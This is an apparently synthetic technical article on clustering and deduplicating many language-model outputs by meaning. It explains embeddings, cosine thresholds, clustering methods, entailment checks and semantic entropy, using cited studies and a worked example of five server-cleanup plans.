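# Grouping and deduplicating many language-model outputs by meaning

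## Why group many model outputs before showing a few?

A language model can generate several hundred answers, ideas or plans for a single request, but many of these candidate outputs repeat one another in different words. To group them by meaning, a program sorts them into groups, each of which should hold outputs with the same meaning, and passes on one representative from each group. Whoever chooses among them then reads perhaps ten items instead of several hundred. This depends on the program recognizing when two texts mean the same thing, which is harder than it looks.

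### Sampling and selection

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt soon produce different text, because each drawn token changes the probabilities for the next.

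A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The software divides the model's raw score *z* for each token by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose one token has an 80 percent chance at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 20 percent, a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio becomes 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 2 to 1 at temperature 2. Outputs are therefore nearly identical at low temperatures and become more varied, and eventually incoherent, as the temperature rises.

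Best-of-n sampling uses this variation by drawing *n* candidate outputs and selecting the best by a score, a vote or a person's choice. If a single draw has a 1 percent chance of containing a good idea, a hundred draws have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. But many of the hundred can be repeats: if the model gives the same answer in 80 percent of its draws, that answer will appear about eighty times.

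Some writers on AI safety have a different reason to separate generating plans from choosing among them. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposes an "open agency" model for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Generative models produce diverse proposals on request, a range of independent critics help people select among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, under budgets and schedules. Most proposals are discarded. Drexler contrasts this with a single opaque agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may be unreadable to anyone else. The arrangement only works if the proposals are diverse, because a reviewer who reads twenty rewordings of one plan still has only one option to consider.

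### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The usual tool for spotting rewordings is the sentence embedding. An encoder model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Each vector can be pictured as an arrow from a common origin, in a space with far more than three dimensions.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction. It equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 37 degrees apart and score 0.8. A program that groups texts by cosine similarity treats two outputs as the same if their score is at or above a threshold. Many researchers use a threshold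 of about 0.8, chosen largely by convention or by looking at examples.

### How repetitive raw samples are

In an early large demonstration of how often model outputs repeat, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. They reasoned that only a small fraction would be any good and that a ranking step could find those later. The prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. The researchers embedded every idea with a small open encoder and dropped any whose cosine similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5 percent, remained. New ideas became rarer as sampling went on, so generating more would have added mostly repeats.

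That 5 percent depends on the threshold, which Si and colleagues set by inspecting pairs of ideas, and it could be wrong in either direction. Among the pairs they print, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" score 0.77 and so count as two ideas, though many readers would call them one. The threshold could also remove distinct ideas, because each idea was compared with every idea before it and small errors accumulate. If the comparison wrongly marked 1 percent of different pairs as duplicates, an idea compared with 200 different ones would be kept only about 13 percent of the time (assuming the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true). The true number of distinct ideas may well be higher than 200.

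In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses per query from each of 25 models, at temperature 1.0. For 79 percent of model-query pairs, the average similarity among the responses exceeded 0.8. Mixing models added less variety than one might hope, because the average similarity between responses from different models was still 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two models from the Qwen family gave the same nine-word answer when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

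Researchers disagree about what such averages prove. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the similarity among a single model's responses, with a mean of 0.805 across 15 mostly newer models. They then measured the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief. Using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they found a median similarity of 0.72 when they separated ideas by clustering the embeddings, and 0.70 when a language model labeled each response from its text alone. Responses to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, so a large part of a high score comes from answering the same question in the same language and at about the same length.

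At the 0.8 threshold, 32 percent of the different-idea pairs passed under the clustering and 20 percent under the labels. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed an AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Cosine similarity predicted whether two responses share an idea with a median AUROC of only 0.727 across 15 prompts.

This weakens the case for cosine similarity as a measure of repetition more than the evidence that models repeat themselves. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, pairs of responses to the same prompt still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. The labels, which don't use embeddings, also show heavy concentration. Of 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent used a river, as did 90.2 percent of the responses from Jiang and colleagues. Neither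 study has a usable set of human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know whether models repeat themselves more than people do, but that matters little to someone with many outputs to read.

More recently, *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted distinct answers instead of averaging cosines. It sampled ten responses from each of six models, at temperature 1.0, to each of 1,000 open-ended queries. A language model then sorted each set of ten by functional equivalence, a criterion from NoveltyBench that groups two responses together if a user who has seen one would gain little from the other. With only the query in the prompt, the average number of distinct answers in ten responses ranged from 2.30 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.67 for GPT-6 Sol.

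These numbers are low for queries chosen to invite variety. Tan and colleagues kept a query only if five trial responses to it had an entropy above 1.4 bits. Entropy measures how spread out the responses are and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of responses in each group. Five responses exceed 1.4 bits only if no answer occurs more than twice, so they must include at least three different answers.

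*MemBubble* mainly studies memory, the stored record of a user's preferences that many assistants now consult. Adding memory reduced the number of distinct answers by 25.0 percent and the entropy by 34.1 percent, on average across five memory mechanisms. All ten samples gave the same answer for about 34 percent of queries with memory, up from about 6 percent without it. One model did all the judging, so its mistakes affect all of these counts. Still, the results suggest that a personalised assistant will produce a more repetitive pool of outputs than one without memory.

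Attempts to get varied outputs from the start, rather than by grouping, have had modest results so far. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts which tokens are eligible according to the model's confidence, at temperature 2.0, but 61.2 percent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Tan and colleagues found little gain from temperatures above 1.0 when memory was used, although rewriting the query ten ways did help. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the metaphor prompt, for instance by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable responses to about 35 percent. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ideas less weight, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

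### Three uses of grouping

People group outputs for different purposes, and a grouping that suits one purpose can fail another. In the time-metaphor example, 617 responses used only one metaphor each. Of these, 525 compare time to a river, 32 to a pickpocket, 24 to a weaver and 22 to a sculptor. The other 14 use seven other metaphors between them.

*Removing duplicates* aims to reduce the amount of reading or computing. Eleven of the 617 metaphors remain, and how often each occurred no longer matters. Si and colleagues, for example, ranked their remaining proposals through five rounds of pairwise comparison, which takes 500 comparisons for 200 proposals and would take 10,000 for 4,000.

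*Finding the majority answer* suits questions with one correct answer, where the answer a model gives most often is frequently right. This method counts the outputs in each group, keeps the largest group and discards the rest. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" must be in the same group, or the count will be wrong. For the metaphors, this method returns the river, which doesn't help someone who wanted a fresh image.

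Drexler's scheme requires *keeping distinct options for a choice*. A person or an evaluator will decide among them, so the seven images that together account for 14 responses belong on the list as much as the river does. How often a plan appears reflects what the model tends to produce, and is only weak evidence that the plan is good.

It seems unwise to pass on only an automatic ranker's top choice, because judgements of ideas on paper are unreliable. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, the best automatic evaluator matched the expert reviewers' verdicts 53.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and the experts matched each other only 56.1 percent of the time. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas by people and by a model, spending over 100 hours each. Reviewers of the written proposals had found the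 model's ideas more novel, but after the ideas were carried out, the human ones scored higher on many measures.

### False merges and false splits

Grouping can produce false merges, which put outputs that differ in a way that matters into one group, and false splits, which put outputs with no such difference into different groups. Which differences matter, and how serious each error is, depend on the use.

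When outputs are grouped for a vote, a false split or a false merge can change the result. Suppose six of ten samples give the correct answer, three in one wording and three in another, while the other four agree on a wrong one. If the six are falsely split into two groups of three, the wrong answer wins with four votes. A false merge can also make a wrong answer win, by adding votes for other answers to its count. In a pool of thousands of research ideas, a false merge is tolerable because it loses only one idea among many.

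Plans are different because somebody may act on them. Consider two plans for moving a customer database to a new server. Both copy the data, check the copy and redirect the traffic, but one keeps the old server for thirty days and the other wipes it the same night. Nearly all of their text could be identical. If a program merges them and shows only the second, the manager who approves it can't tell from the screen that there was a reversible version. If the program instead wrongly splits two equivalent plans into separate groups, the manager spends an extra minute reading and can skip the repetition.

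False splits can still hide real alternatives, though. If a screen has room for five plans and three of them are the same, two different plans may have been left out. Merging nothing would bring back all the duplicates that grouping is meant to remove.

Let *p* be the probability that two plans do not differ in any way that matters, *M* the harm from a false merge and *S* the harm from a false split. Merging the pair does (1 − *p*)*M* harm on average and keeping it apart does *pS*, so merging makes sense only when *p* exceeds *M*/(*M* + *S*). If hiding a plan is 19 times as bad as showing a repeat, *p* must exceed 0.95. A cosine similarity of 0.95 does not meet that condition, because it measures the angle between two vectors and does not directly measure *p*. Estimating *p* from cosine similarity requires collecting human judgements on pairs of the same kind of text and checking how often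 pairs at a given cosine are equivalent. Schaeffer and colleagues call for this kind of calibration, and they know of no instrument that has passed it on today's open-ended prompts.

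## How are outputs grouped with sentence embeddings?

To group outputs with sentence embeddings, a program chooses the text to compare, encodes it as a vector, normalizes the vector, computes cosines between vectors, sorts the outputs into groups and picks a representative for each group. Normalizing and computing cosines are plain arithmetic, but the other steps involve choices, and different choices can produce quite different groups from the same outputs.

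### From text to cosines

The text to compare can be the whole response, only its final answer, or a summary. Using the whole response is simplest, but most of its words may do little to distinguish it from other responses. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) sampled 50 short answers to each of 2,104 questions from several open models and grouped them by embedding. When the question was which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, the answers formed a group of 36, whose representative placed the museum in Antwerp, Belgium, and a group of 14, whose representative placed it in Madrid, Spain. The right answer was Amsterdam. The two representatives are identical except for the place names. Extracting the city from each answer before encoding would remove this shared wording, which tends to raise the cosine similarity between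 all the answers without helping to tell them apart.

Plans rarely have a short final answer to extract. Comparing whole plans is also difficult because many small encoders ignore text beyond the first few hundred tokens. If the last step of a long plan is to wipe the old server, that step may not affect the vector. A summary can fit within the limit, but the model that writes it may leave out the one clause that matters.

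Limited evidence suggests that duplicates are easier to detect in longer, structured texts. *Examining Idea Screening Through Large Language Model-Based Similarity Detection* (Simic and Leible, 2026) tested a tool that looks for duplicate submissions on an idea management platform, using cosine similarity together with a language model's classification. The test used pairs of texts from a higher education institution, some of them short ideas and others long project proposals. Detection was substantially more reliable for the proposals. Near-duplicates remained difficult, and Simic and Leible concluded that people still need to check them. The results favor a structured summary of each plan over a one-line description, but we can't tell whether length or structure helped, because the proposals were both longer and more structured than the ideas.

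Encoding turns the chosen text into a vector. Most encoders compute one vector per token, and the software then either averages these or takes the vector of a special token that stands for the whole text. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared the two methods using four older encoders. With DeBERTa and Electra, the two vectors for the same sentence were almost at right angles (cosine near 0), yet simple classifiers did about equally well with either vector on most types of task in a benchmark of 216 language tasks. With RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together but performance differed widely.

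A cosine therefore depends on how the software made the vectors as well as on what the texts mean, so a program must encode all its outputs in the same way. These four encoders weren't specially trained to place similar sentences near each other, as encoders made for comparing sentences are. The result is a warning about cosines in general, but it doesn't measure how well those specially trained encoders work.

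Normalizing divides each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1. The cosine of two normalized vectors is their dot product, and their squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 × cosine. Programs use different scales for their thresholds. A cosine similarity of 0.85 is the same as a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.15 and a squared Euclidean distance of 0.30. Copying a threshold from one program to another without checking the scale can merge nearly everything or nearly nothing.

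An ordinary computer can compute the cosines for all pairs in seconds, even for thousands of outputs. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* outputs, which is 1,225 for 50 outputs and about 8 million for the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues generated on each topic.

### The greedy seed algorithm

The program now has a cosine for every pair but no groups. Azizi forms groups with a greedy algorithm, which makes each decision once and never revises it. It takes the outputs in the order in which the model generated them, together with a threshold δ:

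1. Take the first output that has no group yet and make it the seed of a new group.
2. Compare the seed with every other output that has no group yet. Add each one whose cosine with the seed is at least δ.
3. Repeat from step 1 until every output has a group.

Azizi used a threshold of 0.7 with the all-mpnet-base-v2 encoder. After grouping, the program sorts the groups by size and takes the most frequent response in each as its representative.

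The algorithm compares outputs only with seeds, so two members of a group may never have been compared with each other. An output also joins the first seed that is close enough, even if a later seed is closer. Both properties make the result depend on the order of the outputs, as Azizi acknowledges.

### An example with five plans

Suppose that someone asks a model how to free space on a file server, and that it produces five plans:

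- P1 copies the old logs to the archive, then deletes the originals.
- P2 has the same steps as P1 in other words.
- P3 deletes the old logs without archiving them.
- P4 buys a larger disk.
- P5 paraphrases P4.

A careful reader would group P1 with P2 and P4 with P5, and leave P3 on its own. The cosines in this example are invented: 0.80 for P1 and P2, 0.92 for P1 and P3, 0.74 for P2 and P3, 0.82 for P4 and P5, and at most 0.50 for every other pair. The values are based on the assumption that P3 shares much of its wording with P1, while P2 says the same thing as P1 in quite different words.

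At a threshold of 0.78, a program that starts from P1 adds both P2 and P3 to its group. If it starts from P2, it adds P1 but not P3, because P2 and P3 score only 0.74. This is the grouping the reader wanted. If it starts from P3, it adds P1 and leaves P2 on its own. The table gives the groups at four thresholds, depending on which of P1, P2 and P3 comes first.

| Threshold | P1 first | P2 first | P3 first |
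|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | {P1, P2, P3} {P4, P5} | {P1, P2, P3} {P4, P5} | {P1, P2, P3} {P4, P5} |
| 0.78 | {P1, P2, P3} {P4, P5} | {P1, P2} {P3} {P4, P5} | {P1, P3} {P2} {P4, P5} |
| 0.85 | {P1, P3} {P2} {P4} {P5} | {P1, P3} {P2} {P4} {P5} | {P1, P3} {P2} {P4} {P5} |
| 0.95 | all separate | all separate | all separate |

Raising the threshold to 0.85 to prevent a false merge makes the grouping worse. The program still merges P1 with P3, the most important pair to keep separate, and it now shows the two pairs of paraphrases as four separate plans.

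No threshold works when P1 is the seed, because it would have to be 0.80 or lower to keep P2 in the group and higher than 0.92 to keep P3 out. The right groups appear only if P2 comes before both P1 and P3 and the threshold is above 0.74 but no higher than 0.80. In a random order, P2 comes before the other two one time in three.

Sorting the outputs before grouping makes the result repeatable, but not necessarily right. A natural rule is to start from the most central output, the one with the smallest total distance to the others. Here that is P1, so at 0.78 the rule always produces the group that hides the missing archive step. It may be more useful to run the algorithm in several random orders and see which outputs change groups. At 0.78, P4 and P5 always stay together but P1, P2 and P3 do not, so a reviewer can focus on those three.

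### Why closeness does not define groups

If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, but closeness between embeddings is not transitive in this way. For example, if three arrows lie in a plane at 0, 35 and 70 degrees, the middle arrow has a cosine of 0.82 with each of the others, while the outer two have a cosine of only 0.34. At a threshold of 0.8, the middle arrow matches both outer arrows, which do not match each other. P2, P1 and P3 form such a chain at a threshold of 0.78. Any method that sorts them into groups must either join a pair below the threshold or separate a pair above it, and methods differ in which they do.

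In agglomerative clustering, the order of the outputs does not affect the groups unless some distances are tied. Every output starts as its own group. The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups and stops when the closest two are farther apart than a chosen distance.

The user has to choose how to measure the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. For the five plans, a cosine similarity threshold of 0.78 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.22. P1 and P3 merge first, at a distance of 0.08, and P4 and P5 follow at 0.18. P2 is then 0.20 from the group {P1, P3} under single linkage, 0.23 under average linkage and 0.26 under complete linkage. Only the first of these is below 0.22, so single linkage adds P2 to the group and the other two methods keep it separate.

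None of the three can produce the reader's groups at any distance, because P1 and P3 are the closest pair and always merge before P2 is considered. The greedy algorithm could produce those groups by luck.

Single linkage also suffers from chaining, in which a group keeps adding outputs that are similar to one member until some members have little in common. Suppose one plan copies the logs, checks the copy and deletes the originals, a second copies the logs and deletes the originals, and a third only deletes them. Each plan differs from the next by one step, so the first and second could pass the threshold, and so could the second and third. Single linkage would then put all three in one group, however different the first and third are. With several hundred outputs, chaining can put most of them in the same group.

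Complete linkage prevents chaining because every pair in a group must pass the threshold. But it produces more false splits, since one low cosine similarity between two paraphrases is enough to keep their groups apart.

The greedy algorithm falls between the two. Each member must be close to the seed, so a chain can't extend beyond the seed's neighbors, but two members can lie on opposite sides of the seed. If the threshold δ is the cosine of an angle θ, two members can be up to 2θ apart, and their cosine can be as low as 2δ² − 1. For a threshold of 0.78, that is about 0.22. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.78 between every two members, the threshold would have to be about 0.94.

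### Fixing the number of groups

*k*-means takes the number of groups, *k*, as its setting instead of a threshold. The program places *k* starting centers in the embedding space, assigns every vector to the nearest center, and moves each center to the mean of its vectors. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on the starting centers, so programs usually try several random sets and keep the grouping whose vectors are closest to their centers.

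In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) compared ways of getting varied stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects from three models. They pooled all the outputs for each prompt, 5,400 in total, and grouped them by *k*-means with 20 random starts, using 12 groups for stories and slogans and 15 for unusual uses. Each method's variety score depended on how evenly its outputs were spread over these groups.

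Ibrahim and colleagues chose 12 and 15 groups by rule of thumb and do not treat these as the true numbers of categories. This is reasonable for their purpose, because they apply the same coarse division to every method, but it would not work for removing duplicates. With 5,400 slogans in 12 groups, the average group holds 450, and a reader who saw one slogan from each would miss most of the different ideas. They also warn that measures based on embeddings may miss distinctions that matter to human judges.

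*k*-means requires the number of clusters, *k*, to be set in advance, but nobody knows beforehand how many different plans a model will produce for a new request. If *k* is too small, the algorithm has to merge outputs with different meanings, and if *k* is too large, it has to split paraphrases.

The silhouette score is a common way to choose *k*, the number of groups. For each output, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its group, and let *b* be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), which is near 1 when the output is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative when it is closer to another group. An output alone in its group scores 0 by convention. The program tries several values of *k*, averages the scores of all outputs for each value, and keeps the value with the highest average.

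For the five plans, take all the unstated cosines to be 0.50. The best groups that *k*-means can find are then:

| Number of groups | Groups | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {P1, P2, P3} {P4, P5} | 0.64 |
| 3 | {P1, P3} {P2} {P4, P5} | 0.51 |
| 4 | {P1, P3} {P2} {P4} {P5} | 0.26 |

The silhouette score selects two groups, so P3 is lost in P1's group. Setting the number of groups to three does not help, because *k*-means then makes the wrong three groups. The reader's groups score only 0.18, lower than anything in the table. P1 alone scores −0.60 because it is closer to P3 than to its own paraphrase. The silhouette measures how cleanly the vectors separate, so a high score is misleading when the vectors misrepresent what the plans mean.

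The silhouette also needs at least two groups, so it cannot show that all the outputs belong in one. Having only one group is common among the models with memory that Tan and colleagues tested, and a program that chooses *k* by silhouette would still divide those equivalent answers.

For candidate outputs, a threshold is usually easier to justify than a fixed number of groups, because it lets the number of groups vary with the request. *k*-means, which uses a fixed number, is better suited to a rough overview of a large pool.

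### Picking a representative

After grouping, the program must choose one output to show from each group. Azizi picks the most frequent response. This works for short factual answers, which often recur word for word, but long plans almost never repeat exactly, so every member of a group would tie with a count of one.

Another choice is the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group. In {P1, P2, P3}, the totals are 0.28 for P1, 0.46 for P2 and 0.34 for P3, so the medoid is P1. The reader sees a plan that archives the logs and doesn't learn that P3 leaves that step out. In a group of two, both members always have the same total, so the choice depends on an arbitrary rule, such as taking whichever came first. For {P1, P3}, that rule determines whether the reader sees the plan that archives the logs.

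A farthest-first rule can also choose representatives without forming groups. It starts with the medoid of the whole pool, then repeatedly adds the output farthest from those already selected. In one of their methods, Ibrahim and colleagues used this rule to select three outputs from a pool of 150, then showed the three to the model and asked for something different. The rule fails on the five plans, although it seems well suited to filling a short list with varied options. It selects P1, then P4 or P5, then P2, then whichever of P4 and P5 remains, and finally P3. A screen with room for four plans would show both pairs of paraphrases and leave out P3, the plan that deletes the logs without archiving them.

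Whichever rule it uses, the program should record which outputs each representative replaces, so that someone can recover them. *Camel.utils.deduplication*, part of CAMEL-AI's library for building AI agents, returns a record that links each duplicate to the text it duplicates.

### Setting the threshold

Si and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8, Azizi used 0.7, and CAMEL-AI's software defaults to 0.65. These thresholds mean little unless the encoder is known. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compares encoders on the same sentence pairs and finds that a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Trained encoders tend to place their vectors in a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated texts have high cosines, and how high depends on the encoder.

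The effect can be large enough to make a threshold useless. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) studies caches, which store a model's answers and reuse them when a similar query arrives. With MiniLM, a small encoder, random pairs of queries had an average cosine of about 0, and the experiments used a threshold of 0.55. With gte-base, random pairs averaged between 0.69 and 0.76, so at 0.55 nearly every query would have matched every other. gte-base needed a threshold of 0.85, and one component of the system needed 0.95 because at 0.90 it matched 47 to 89 percent of neighboring queries that only shared a topic.

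Azizi kept the answers and the 0.7 grouping threshold fixed and changed only the encoder. For one set of trivia questions, the reference answer matched one of the groups for 78.0 percent of questions with all-mpnet-base-v2, 93.7 percent with bge-large-en-v1.5 and 100 percent with e5-large-v2. The match rate rose because, at 0.7, the two larger encoders merged too many answers, and the rule for matching groups to reference answers, which relied partly on the same encoder, accepted too many matches. Azizi warns against choosing an encoder or threshold just because it gives the highest match rate, and recommends tuning both on data kept separate from the final calibration and test data.

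The cache study adjusts the threshold to each encoder without human labels by setting it at the median cosine between a query and its nearest neighbor, which was about 0.55 for MiniLM and 0.85 for gte-base. This makes encoders comparable in how often they find a match, but not in how often the match is right. About half of the texts will have a neighbor at or above the threshold whether the pool is full of repeats or has none, so this threshold is a poor way to measure how repetitive a pool is.

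*An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) detects reusable pieces of program code and uses four compatibility checks to help set its cosine threshold. For each encoder, it tries 200 thresholds, counts the pairs that pass both the threshold and the checks, and selects the highest threshold that still gives the maximum count. In this study, a strong match has a cosine of about 0.71 for BGE-small but about 0.92 for E5-small, which gives most distinct pairs a cosine near 0.85. The method could work for plans only if a program could run similar checks on them, such as whether both plans keep a backup. Without such checks, the lowest threshold always gives the highest count.

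Mapping cosines to human ratings makes them interpretable. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* fits an increasing function from cosines to ratings for each encoder, using sentence pairs rated by people. After this adjustment, different encoders give similar scores to the same pair, and a single threshold gives nearly the same precision for every encoder.

But an increasing function never changes the order of the pairs, so if P1 and P3 have a higher cosine than P1 and P2, they will also have a higher adjusted score. This kind of calibration allows the same threshold to be used with different encoders, but it can't fix an encoder that scores a dangerous variant as more similar than a harmless paraphrase. General similarity ratings may not help either, because a person could reasonably rate P1 and P3 as very similar.

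The more direct approach is the calibration that Schaeffer and colleagues call for, in which people label pairs of the same kind of text as equivalent or not. The labeled pairs should cover all cosines above the proposed threshold, with a separate count for each band, such as 0.80 to 0.85. If a false merge is 19 times as harmful as a missed one, as in the earlier ratio, fewer than 5 percent of the merges in a band should be false. Finding no false merges among about 59 randomly chosen pairs from the band would support that with 95 percent confidence, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. If one of those merges is false, more pairs are needed.

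Labels like these can also show that no threshold will work. Normally the share of true paraphrases should rise with the cosine. If the labelers instead find different plans like P1 and P3 at 0.92 and paraphrases like P1 and P2 at 0.80, moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and the program needs a different test of whether two plans are the same.

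## How can a system check that two outputs mean the same thing?

When an encoder places a dangerous variant closer than a harmless paraphrase, a program can use a model to check whether two texts are equivalent instead of relying on distance. Unlike an encoder, which processes each text separately, the checking model processes both together, so a single clause such as "without archiving them" can determine the result. The checker may be an entailment model, a classifier trained on pairs that people have labeled, or an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to compare two outputs. All of them require far more computation per pair than a cosine.

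### Bidirectional entailment

A system can check whether two outputs mean the same thing by testing whether each entails the other, which is called bidirectional entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The archive holds every log from May" entails "The archive holds some logs from May", but the second doesn't entail the first, so their meanings differ.

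Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, built a grouping method on this test. Their checker was DeBERTa-large, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that classifies the relation between two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The program attaches the question to each answer before the comparison, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it does entail "The capital of France is Paris." The grouping works as follows:

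1. Put the first output in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next output with one member of each existing group, in both directions.
3. Add the output to the first group for which both directions are entailment. If there is no such group, start a new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every output has a group.

This resembles the greedy seed algorithm, but the user does not have to choose a cosine threshold. It works well on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 generated answers by hand, and the checker was right 92.7 percent of the time for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 percent for CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage.

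Grouping by embedding can do nearly as well as entailment on short answers if the distance threshold is well tuned. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) used 131 questions with several correct short answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. A person sorted 100 responses to each question by meaning. For questions whose responses had more than one meaning, entailment grouping agreed with the person on 85 percent of pairs with a small entailment model and 84 percent with GPT-4o-mini. Grouping by embedding agreed on 82 percent at a cosine distance of 0.05, but only 66 percent at 0.15. The main benefit of entailment here was that it didn't require finding the right distance. Answers of a few words are also unlikely to have the problem that arises with plans, where a lot of shared wording surrounds one important difference.

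A checker that makes no mistakes groups the five plans for freeing space on a file server the way the careful reader wanted. P1 and P2 entail each other, as do P4 and P5, but P3 contradicts P1 because it rules out archiving. The checker does not use the cosine similarity of 0.92 between P1 and P3.

The case is harder if P3 reads only "delete the old logs." P1 then entails P3, since archiving the logs and deleting the originals does delete the old logs. P3 does not entail P1, because it does not mention the archive, so the two-way test still keeps them apart. A looser test that accepted any pair where one text entails the other and neither contradicts the other would merge them.

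The strict version of the test produces false splits, so it is tempting to loosen it. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024) describes two accurate accounts of heating ice that fail the test because they give the information in a different order. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports that "1 October 1998" and "1998" went into different groups in one case, although the question was probably not about the day. A version of P2 that adds "run this overnight" could be split from P1 in the same way.

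False merges occur too. The blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper of the same title, describes a system that treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer when the question was which part of the body encephalitis inflames, so the difference mattered. For longer answers, the group moved to a looser criterion it calls "non-defeating" entailment. This may suit factual answers, where an extra detail seldom changes whether the answer is right, but it could wrongly merge a plan that includes a backup with one that doesn't.

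Grewal and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no test with the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. This measures how much a set of responses varies and takes little compute, but it doesn't form groups, and it depends on the same cosines that ranked P3 closer to P1 than P2.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues wanted groups in order to detect when a model is guessing. A model that gives several conflicting answers to the same question is probably unsure, whereas a model that gives one answer in several wordings is not. Semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings:

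SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the total probability of all the texts in group *c*, and the sum runs over the groups. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so the discrete version by Farquhar and colleagues uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The groups' shares p are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy terms, −p ln p, are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to 0.90 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms; 0.90 nats is 1.30 bits.) If all ten answers were in one group, the entropy would be 0. If the program counted ten different wordings as ten different answers, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and the model would look far less certain than it is.

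Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the groups. In the 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, prompted to say whether one answer entails another. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores shared meaning.

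Those models are now several generations old, and the advantage may not fully carry over to newer ones. One rival method shows a model its own sampled answers and measures the probability it assigns to the main answer being true. This method scored 0.698 in the same comparison but seemed to improve with model size.

In *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 1,670 questions from an examination for obstetricians and gynecologists, ten times each. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities. But the semantic clustering succeeded for only 30 percent of the questions. The entropy remained informative even when the clustering was incomplete, because a rough count of meanings is enough to flag uncertainty. An interface that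 shows one output from each group needs more accurate clustering, since every false merge hides an output and every false split repeats one.

Entropy also means something different for open-ended requests. Ten sound plans that each take a different approach have the highest possible entropy, and they are what someone asking for options wants.

### Estimating entropy from few samples

Ten samples often miss the rarer answers, so the discrete formula tends to give too low a value. McCabe and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the most common, the third most common is one-third as likely, and so on. With more than four meanings, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten samples.

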